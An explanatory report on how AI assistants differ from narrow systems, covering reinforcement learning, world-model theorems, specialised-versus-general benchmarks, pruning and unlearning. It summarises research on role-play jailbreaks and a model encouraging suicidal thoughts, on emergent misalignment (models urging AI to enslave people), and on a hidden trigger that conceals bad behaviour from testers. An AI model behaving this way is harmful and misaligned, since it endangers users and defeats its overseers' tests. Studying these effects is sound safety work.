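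On a test of school mathematics, the base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning 97.2%. On harder problems, the gap between the hybrid and the trained model was wider. The hybrid scored 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%, while the base model scored 61.1%. Across four pairs of models and three tests, the hybrid recovered about 76% of what reinforcement learning had added, though it pushed the base model at only about 5 to 12% of the words. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, the base model got worse.

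So reinforcement learning mostly taught these models when to use kinds of reasoning they already had. But for models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, the hybrid recovered only 11%. Imitation may have given them something new, or the search may have missed the right directions, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. All the tests were in mathematics.

Combining known skills is harder, as Qu's own experiment shows. A small Qwen model learned two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. It did each perfectly but never solved a problem that required both, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because no attempt earned a reward. After a hundred worked examples of combinations, the model succeeded 6.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%.

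A Gemma model behaved differently. It also failed all 64 attempts at each of the test's 150 mixed problems, but reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to 47.6% without any worked combinations. Qu later found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and these rare successes were probably enough for learning to begin. The 9,600 failed attempts therefore did not mean that the model could not learn the ability, which is a problem for anyone who tests a base model to find out what it could learn.

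Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than make good answers more common, but it needs something to reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a trainer who scores only final answers may need exponentially many scores to improve much on the base model. Fine-tuning can also come too late to teach a skill easily. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model pretrained only on flawless solutions to mathematics problems did not learn to correct errors, and fine-tuning could not teach it to do so without lasting about as long as pretraining.

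Qu divides models into those that need only amplification, those that need to learn combinations and those that lack the basic skills, but treats these groups as regions of a continuous space. The boundaries depend on the number of attempts, the task and the training method. On this evidence, the assistant stages make existing abilities far more reliable and sometimes combine them, but a model does not cross a single fixed boundary when those stages begin.

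### A character already present in the base model

The assistant's manner seems to have a similar origin. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same questions while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay almost at the end with the evaluator and consultant.

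The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activations of the ordinary assistant minus the average across the roles. To find out whether the later training stages had created it, they took the axis from the finished assistants and added it to the activations of two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants. So the base models already contained something like a helpful professional character. Later training made this character the default and added associations, including the idea of being an AI.

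The default is also easy to disturb. In simulated conversations about programming, the models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis. They drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. In one conversation, a model that had drifted encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompts that told a model to play a harmful character produced harmful responses 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Without those prompts, the rate was below 5%.

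As a remedy, they limited how far the activations could move. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1), and τ the lowest permitted position along it. Whenever *h · v* falls below τ, the software replaces *h* with

h + (τ − h · v) × v

This moves the activations back to τ along the axis and changes nothing else about them. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The models had at most 70 billion weights and did not use reasoning, so the results may not apply to Astra or Claude. But they suggest that a base model and an assistant differ partly in where their activations lie along the axis, which a conversation can change.

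### The task as an input

If none of the training stages contains an obvious threshold, a difference in kind might still lie in what the finished system takes as its input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a notation that makes this explicit. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions:

a ~ π( · | h, g)

Here *a* is the next action, *h* is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and *g* is the task. The policy π gives a probability for each possible action. For AlphaGo, *g* is always "win this game of Go", so one could leave it out. For an assistant, *g* comes from the user's request, and the same policy is used for every task.

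Giving the task as an instruction is probably the strongest candidate for a difference in kind. A narrow system's designers fix its task, whereas an assistant receives its tasks after its designers have finished their work, so they cannot list its uses in advance.

When a task is given as an instruction, the standard of success comes with the request. Like an assistant, AlphaGo could meet more situations than anyone can list, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. But its designers had one rule for scoring a game, which covered every position the program would ever reach, so they could test it on positions nobody had seen before and still know whether it had done well. An assistant's user might ask for a bedtime story about a particular toy rabbit, or for a plan to evacuate a nursing home. The developer has not decided what a good answer to either request would be, and may not have decided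 whether the assistant should answer at all.

However, even a thermostat accepts a goal as input when someone turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees. Ruthenis's argument had the same problem with universality, an all-or-nothing property that very simple machines turned out to have. An assistant differs from a thermostat in how many goals it accepts and how well it achieves them, and many systems fall in between. Some robot vacuum cleaners can take an instruction to clean only the kitchen, and the voice assistants of the 2010s could set alarms, play songs and handle a few dozen other kinds of request.

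General-purpose computers are another awkward case, since nobody could list their uses in advance either. But someone has to write a program that tells the computer what to do at each step, and that person usually has some idea of what the program is for. An assistant can work out the steps from the goal alone. This is again a difference of degree. The better an assistant is at working out the steps, the less its developers can rely on a user's lack of skill to limit what the user achieves.

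The designers can list every goal that the thermostat, the vacuum cleaner or AlphaGo will accept, but they can't do this for Astra. This seems to be a real distinction, and a safety case can go through the goals one by one only when the full list can be written. The distinction doesn't show how a system works inside, though, and a system whose goals can't all be listed could still be almost useless, such as a base model that accepts any text and does nothing well.

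People who deploy an assistant can also try to make it narrow again. A railway company might add a standing instruction to discuss only train times. But this instruction is just more text in the model's input, and the underlying model still accepts other tasks. The jailbreak rates that Lu and colleagues measured show how badly such a restriction could fail if only the model's good behaviour enforced it. Fine-tuning the model on train times alone may not help either, because narrow fine-tuning can have broad side effects. It would be safer to put a conventional program around the model that lets through only a station name and a time.

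### What an agent must know to reach many goals

An agent that can reach many goals must contain a good deal of information about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for goal-conditioned agents, which take a goal as input and choose actions to reach it.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with some probability *P*. A world model here is an estimate of this probability for every combination of starting state, action and resulting state. An accurate world model is enough to simulate the environment.

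The simplest goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require particular actions. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The **goal depth**, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If the repair takes six operations, each with its own required result, and finding the engineer takes one, then *n* is 6.

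An agent has a **failure rate** of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose that an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to *n*, where *n* is more than 1. The theorem guarantees that someone who can see only how the agent responds to goals can calculate an estimate, P̂, of each probability, with an error of at most

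|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the agent is a robot, and a door opens with probability 0.3 each time the robot pushes it. An examiner who does not know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than *k* times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result.

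When *k* is 2, the chance of the door opening at most twice is 38%, so the robot presses blue. When *k* is 3, the chance of it opening at most three times is 65%, so it presses red. The examiner tries every *k* from 0 to 9, notes where the robot switches from blue to red, and concludes, without anyone touching the door, that it opens about three times in ten. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, the estimate would be finer. A robot with a higher failure rate may press the wrong button when the two chances are close, which makes it harder to tell where the switch occurs.

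### One step and several steps

The table gives the limit on the error when *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. For a depth of 10, the limit is √(0.5 / (9 × 0.9)) = √(0.5 / 8.1) ≈ 0.25.

| Goal depth, n | Largest possible error under the theorem |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

An error limit of 0.75 is useless, since every estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the right answer. In this example the limit becomes informative only at a depth of 4. After that it falls smoothly, and halving it takes roughly four times the depth.

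Long goals matter more than a low failure rate. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.9 at a depth *n* of 901 has the same error limit as one with a failure rate of 0.1 at a depth of 101, because (*n* − 1)(1 − δ) is 90 for both. So even an agent that does badly compared with the best possible one must contain an accurate world model if its failure rate stays below 1 on very long goals.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. For an event with a 1% probability, the error limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent might therefore act as if the event never happens, even though it could be the one that matters most when a robot works near people.

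Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate results, where each goal is to reach one of a set of states with the next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no useful limit on any of the environment's probabilities, and an estimate from it could be wrong by as much as 1. For example, an agent that wants to open a door on its next push needs to know only which of two doors is more likely to open. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

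Together, the two theorems show that an agent needs a world model if it reliably reaches goals with many steps, but not if it only looks one step ahead. This is a rare example of a proven difference in kind. But as the table shows, the amount the agent must know increases gradually, and an agent just past the dividing line may need to know very little.

Whether a system needs a world model also does not depend on whether it is narrow or general. AlphaGo can only play Go, yet it looks many moves ahead, and its engineers gave it a perfect model of how the board responds to a move. A system could answer one-step requests from a thousand domains without needing such a model.

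The theorem is more relevant to generality than that suggests, because its proof needs so few goals. The examiner above used one family of either-or goals to learn about the door. An agent trained to handle a fairly small set of such goals would have to contain enough information to plan, in principle, for any goal in the same environment. Developers who restrict the training goals therefore cannot assume they have restricted what the system knows.

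But an agent that contains a world model may not use it. Richens and colleagues proved that the information is present in the agent's policy, and they say explicitly that they did not prove the agent plans with it. In Ruthenis's terms, they showed that the agent has a world model, but not that it has a planner. An agent could have all the information it needs for a new goal and still be unable to turn it into a plan.

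The second theorem shows only that an agent with one-step goals does not need a world model, and the agent may acquire one anyway. Developers who give a system only one-step goals, much as others propose limiting time and resources, therefore can't be sure that this will keep it from learning how the world works. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time, but Zhu points out that their training text is full of descriptions of actions and their results.

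### From small environments to real assistants

The theorem assumes conditions that an office or a hospital does not meet. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees the whole state and responds the same way to the same history and goal.

Richens and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the failure rate holding for every goal. They generated one random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. All the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The researchers could still extract world models with low average errors, and the errors shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average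 performance is enough for extracting a world model, at least in a very small world.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension allows agents that act partly at random, as assistants usually do when they choose their words. It requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser: for the example in the table, it is about 0.12 at a depth of 101, compared with 0.07.

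The other extension covers agents that cannot see the whole state. Surprisingly, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. A robot that cannot see the door can still know how often it opens, and can choose the right button without ever finding out whether it achieved the goal. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the result could fail, because an agent to which everything always looks the same would not need to know how the world actually behaves.

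That limitation matters for assistants because users often judge them by what appears on a screen. A person who asks for a report that looks right has set a goal about observations, which an agent may reach without a correct model of the business the report describes.

Cifuentes also showed that the agent does not need to be competent at such a wide range of goals. For agents that do not act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

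Another difficulty is that no real agent is likely to meet the theorem's conditions at every depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers imperfect agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the present state. It proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, each of these agents will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. A competent agent should therefore have an accurate model of some parts of its world and a poor one of others.

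One proposal is to check an agent one transition at a time. In a web-shopping task, for example, success may depend on logging in or submitting the order form, and the agent's ideas about the rest of the site may hardly matter. If the agent performs well on goals that isolate one transition, the error limit for that transition is much tighter. With *P* at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and a depth of 10, the limit is about 0.09, compared with 0.25 in the original theorem. The procedure uses the true probability as a reference, so it is better suited to checking an agent's grasp of a known transition than to learning about an unknown one.

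Users also rarely describe an assistant's surroundings in full, so it may have to work out which company's files it is looking at or which version of a program is running. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do not know which of several environments they are in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that reliably gets out of both must have different memories when it reaches the junction in each building, because it sees the same thing there. Yamin and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the memories must differ more completely as the agent gets closer to perfect performance.

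This may be part of why Astra did so much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Developers can control whether a model keeps its reasoning, and a model that loses it between steps will struggle to adapt to an environment that nobody has described to it.

None of these results shows how good any present assistant's world model is. To apply the original theorem to Astra, someone would need its failure rate on goals of a known depth, measured against the best possible agent. For most office work, nobody knows what the best possible agent could achieve. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with human professionals instead, and it does not break the projects down into sub-goals. The scores suggest that assistants can now complete many long jobs, which makes it more plausible that they contain fairly accurate models of the relevant software and files.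 The theorems don't show how far those models extend beyond the jobs that developers have tested.

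## Whether specialised systems can match general ones

A general assistant may have a good deal of information about its surroundings that its developers have never tested for. Developers could avoid much of this problem by building a narrow system, which needs less information and has fewer ways to use it. But few hospitals, banks or software companies will choose a narrow system for safety if a general assistant does the same job much better.

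A fair comparison would give a narrow system and a general one the same budget and the same start date. Companies have little reason to run that experiment, so most of the evidence comes from contests and product announcements in which several things differ at once.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school pupils. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 600 points in total, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi, and later ran a more general model, o3, on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both.

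OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving its reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Other software then ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs. The system scored 213 points, which put it near the middle of the field. It would have scored about 156 if it had submitted 50 programs at random for each problem.

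OpenAI built no such procedure for o3. The model wrote about a thousand programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

The two systems also differed on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the people who enter them.

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it beats |
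|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

These ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 510 points means the stronger competitor should finish ahead about 95% of the time. Specialising raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 2,214. Most of that gain came from the engineers' procedure, but o3 then did better without it.

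The comparison was uneven because OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems had also learned from more recent data. Nobody knows how o1-ioi would have done with the same training.

When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs for each problem instead of 50, it scored 362.14, just enough for gold. This suggests that it had often written a good program that the selection procedure failed to pick. In training, o3 had learned to check its own work. On some problems it wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs with those of its fast one. This did part of the job of the procedure that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

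Specialisation looked much better two years later. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, built a system for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, under the contestants' time limits and without internet access. It scored 535.4 points, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

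Their system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote 200 programs and submitted 10 that differed from one another, and the scores guided its next attempts. In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted the best 10. This procedure is highly specialised, but the model was adapted from a general one. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, a language model with 550 billion weights, on solutions from GLM-5.2, another general model.

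They had compared several models on the 2025 olympiad, using single attempts without any rounds of correction.

| Model | Share of the points |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion weights) | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano after specialised training | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion weights) | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra after training on GLM-5.2's solutions | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% |

Specialised training let the small model overtake a general model 18 times its size, although it stayed slightly behind that model on two other programming tests. This is useful for anyone who wants a cheap system for one job. But GLM-5.2 outperformed every specialised model in the table, including the one trained on GLM-5.2's own solutions.

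The rounds of correction added far more than the fine-tuning, raising an earlier version of the specialised Ultra model from 304 points to 502 on the 2025 problems. A comparison at equal cost would have to put GLM-5.2 through the same rounds. The special adjustments for the 2026 contest also mattered little, because the standard version of the procedure averaged 521.72 points on the same problems, also above the best human.

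### Mathematics

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is narrower than any of these systems. It takes a mathematical statement in Lean and searches for a proof or a disproof, so a user cannot ask it for anything else. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A network with 3 billion weights suggests next steps from what remains to be proved and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search procedure uses those suggestions to decide which lines of argument to follow, much as AlphaGo's search decided which moves to explore.

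At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. However, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

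A year later an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35 points and reached gold-medal standard. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI's model also scored 35, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). In July 2026 AI models from Huawei and RedNote each scored 42. *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (Jurnalul, 2026) reports that the olympiad's organisers graded both, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

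These results aren't directly comparable, because the problems change every year and the later systems had the benefit of later research. The 2025 version of Gemini was also partly specialised. Google had trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, and had given it a collection of good solutions to consult and some general hints on olympiad problems.

AlphaProof, too, was partly general in origin. Its network first learned from about 300 billion words and fragments of code and mathematical text. A language model based on Gemini then produced its practice problems by turning about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Without a general model, the researchers would have had far fewer problems, because people have written relatively few in Lean.

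AlphaProof kept one important advantage over the Gemini model of 2025. Lean checks every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so a user who trusts Lean and has stated the problem correctly doesn't need to trust the network. Gemini's proofs needed expert human graders. But a general model can use the same checker, as Claude did for the Riemann hypothesis. The safety comes from the checker accepting only a narrow range of outputs, so the system that writes the proof doesn't have to be narrow.

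### Proteins

In biology, each kind of system outperforms the other on some tasks. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For some years, biologists have used specialised networks to predict these shapes and design new ones.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported testing whether its general models could do the same work with only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. The table combines figures from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The "internal model" is a stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

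| Task, in computer tests | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (internal model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Work out how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a protein's whole shape from its sequence | 0.38 out of 1 (internal model) | 0.93 out of 1 (ESMFold2) |

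In the last row, the general model does much worse than the specialised one. OpenAI's general models have improved at this task but remain far behind. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6 and 0.26 for GPT-6.2.

OpenAI's partner Onava also made some of the proteins in a laboratory. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and 35 of the 322 candidates did. However, specialised models chose the amino acids to produce those shapes and helped select the candidates. The original study of RFdiffusion reported a higher success rate, though such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter their designs before testing.

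GPT-6.2 also redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to their target. Of the 182 designs, 128 still bound, but GPT-6.2 started from antibodies that already worked.

A plausible explanation for the pattern in the table is that predicting a shape from a sequence is an ideal task for a narrow network, because the input and the answer are always of the same kind and biologists have collected a very large number of solved examples. Design problems vary much more in what the user wants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* points out that a specialised model usually needs new software or further training before it can use a new kind of information. By contrast, researchers could tell GPT-6.2 which two atoms formed a bond, for example, and ask it to work out the rest.

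Outside scientists disagree about how far general models will catch up with specialised ones. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* describes a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, in which Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did. It also reports a suspicion that language models are partly reproducing their training data. OpenAI has not said what biological data it used, so outsiders can't easily check whether its models do this.

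The division of labour between general and specialised systems in the laboratory may matter more for control than their scores. A general model that can use ESMFold2 gets most of the benefit of a specialised network without specialising itself. Narrow systems can therefore remain the best at their own tasks and still not replace general ones, because general systems will use them as tools.

### Why breadth can help

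When a narrow system does worse than a general one, it may be because it never learned something that broader training data would have taught it. Michaud and colleagues showed how this can happen using an extension of parity puzzles, in which a network must learn which few bits determine whether the answer is odd or even.

The networks received 64 bits, along with signals indicating which puzzle to solve. Each of four simple puzzles depended on a different set of four bits, and a composite puzzle depended on all 16 of those bits. A network that has learned the simple puzzles can solve the composite one by combining their four answers.

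The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five puzzles, and 27 learned the composite puzzle. They trained another 40 on the composite puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. The successful networks typically needed fewer than 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were composite.

As in the basic puzzle, a network gains nothing until it has found the whole set of bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so the simple puzzles break one nearly impossible search into four manageable ones.

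Networks with two layers between input and output learned faster than networks with one, and more of them succeeded (27 versus 19). This fits the idea that the earlier layer solves the simple puzzles and the later layer combines them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because networks with one layer also learned more easily from the mixture.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Their counterexample is self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a huge library of text, so driving evidently doesn't depend on most of what a language model learns.

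The experiment also suggests that a system needs training on the prerequisites of its task, which is a weaker conclusion than "general training is best". The networks needed the four puzzles that made up the composite one, but an unrelated puzzle would presumably not have helped. A developer who knew all the prerequisites of a job could train a system on only those. The list is obvious for parity puzzles, but for writing software it might include arithmetic, English, some idea of what accountants or nurses do all day, and much else that nobody would think to write down. Training on everything includes the prerequisites without the developer having to know what they are.

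Developers who want a narrow system could therefore train a network on broad data, so that it learns whatever it needs, and then remove the skills that the job doesn't require.

### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron (a single unit in a layer) a score for how much the network's work on the chosen task depends on it:

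score = | average loss without the neuron − average loss with it |

They removed the neurons with the lowest scores, then trained the remaining network on the chosen task to repair the damage. Distillation, the main alternative, trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the probabilities the large one assigns to each possible answer.

One test was to recognise handwritten even digits. The researchers started with a network that recognised all ten digits and had two layers of 1,200 neurons each. They looked for the smallest network that would get 97% of even digits right. Pruning produced smaller networks from less data than either distillation or training from scratch. Of the three methods, only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

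They then tried to make a language model that specialised in the programming language Python. They pruned a version of Llama with about a billion weights and compared the results with new models, some trained from scratch and others distilled from a version with 8 billion. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python text considerably better. The researchers describe this result as tentative and did not tune the settings for each model. The comparison also leaves out the training of the original Llama model, which is reasonable only for a developer who already has such a model.

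So a small specialised model can gain ability from a large general one with modest resources. This does not show that the small model is also narrow, and Michaud and colleagues did not test that for the language models. They measured how well the pruned models handled Python, but not what else the models could still do.

There is reason to doubt that much was lost. After some retraining, the language models did about as well with randomly chosen parts removed as with the lowest-scoring parts removed. If Python skill sat in its own set of neurons, random cuts should have done more harm. The skill seems to be spread widely, and other skills probably depend on many of the same neurons.

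The parity networks made this overlap easier to see. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then pruned them to keep only the ability to solve one family. In many cases, a little retraining brought back some ability on the other. How much returned varied with the random starting weights, so the skills could be easier to separate in one network than in another with the same training.

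A further round of training helped. It used only the puzzle the researchers wanted to keep, and minimised

loss + λ × (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + …)

Here ‖w₁‖ is the length of the first neuron's list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a neuron from length 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the penalty as much as shrinking it from 2.0 to 1.9, so a neuron that doesn't help with the task keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. This removes whole neurons instead of making all of them slightly smaller. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill however many neurons they kept.

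That experiment successfully removed a skill from a network, but the networks were tiny and the puzzles had nothing in common. When the researchers used the same penalty on the Llama model, its predictions of Python got slightly worse, and simple pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient.

Michaud and colleagues relate their results to what generality consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, as in Epoch's "contingent" world, developers should be able to transfer the useful ones into a small model and leave out the rest. If generality comes mostly from one unified method, a narrow system as strong as a general one would have to contain that method, and would be narrow only in what it knew. The pruning experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a separate skill can also be spread over many neurons.

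### Narrowing a model by further training

Companies that want a specialised model usually fine-tune a general one on examples of the job, which can weaken its other abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught a general language model to produce protein structures with the help of a specialised component. Its accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. That loss is annoying for someone who wants a general model, but much too small to make the model narrow.

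Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the task it targets. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every response in the training data contained code with a security flaw, and none mentioned it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind.

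The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model sometimes recommended that AI enslave people or gave dangerous or illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It was nearly absent in weaker models, but the more recent GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

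Control experiments help to explain this misalignment. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The insecure code alone therefore cannot be the cause. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind it matters. An assistant that secretly gives its user flawed code is acting like a malicious character, and training may reproduce that behaviour most easily by making the model more like that character in general.

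Other research supports this explanation. Betley and colleagues describe a group that looked inside affected models and found a feature associated with toxic characters. Fine-tuning had strengthened this feature, which then became active in conversations unrelated to code. This resembles the finding that base models already contain something like a helpful professional, which later training makes the default. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, so the training stages that create an assistant are not the only cause.

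That experiment shows how a model can look to a tester like a pure programming system when its wider abilities and tendencies have only become harder to reach. After fine-tuning on code, the base model answered every question with code, whatever the subject. But when the researchers placed the same questions inside the code of a small web application, the model often gave misaligned answers.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem in other ways. GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked it to reply in a format that resembled its training examples. In another experiment, the model behaved badly only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

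The researchers tracked models from the Qwen family through fine-tuning and found no convenient point to stop after a model had learned the task but before it changed more widely. After about 40 steps, the insecure models began to show more signs of misalignment than the secure ones, while performance on the task was still improving.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how fast it learned at different stages. They were looking for a schedule that taught the task equally well with less general damage, but none made a meaningful difference. As a possible reason, they cite earlier work which found that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than in only one area. A narrow change requires the network to learn both the new behaviour and where it applies.

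The insecure code was deliberately bad, but most companies fine-tune on data they believe to be good. The results with secure code suggest that this is usually much safer, though it may not be entirely safe. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

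Several remedies look promising. Betley and colleagues report another group's finding that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. The same group found that brief further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably, even when the examples came from a different field. Other researchers reduced it by suppressing the relevant activations during fine-tuning. These methods reduce the bad behaviour but leave the model just as general. GPT-4o could still discuss politics and medicine after learning to write insecure code, and learning to write secure code would not have removed that ability either.

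### Removing knowledge before or after training

Developers who want a model to lack a particular ability can try filtering the relevant material out of its training data. They can also try unlearning, which is further training intended to remove specific knowledge from a finished model.

Unlearning takes far less compute than training a new model, because it starts from an existing one. But it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this by retraining models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned. They then asked the models about the remaining facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

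This resembles what happened when Michaud and colleagues pruned their parity networks without the penalty. It matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can retrain them. Unlearning may still be useful in a model that stays on the company's computers, where users can send prompts but can't change the weights.

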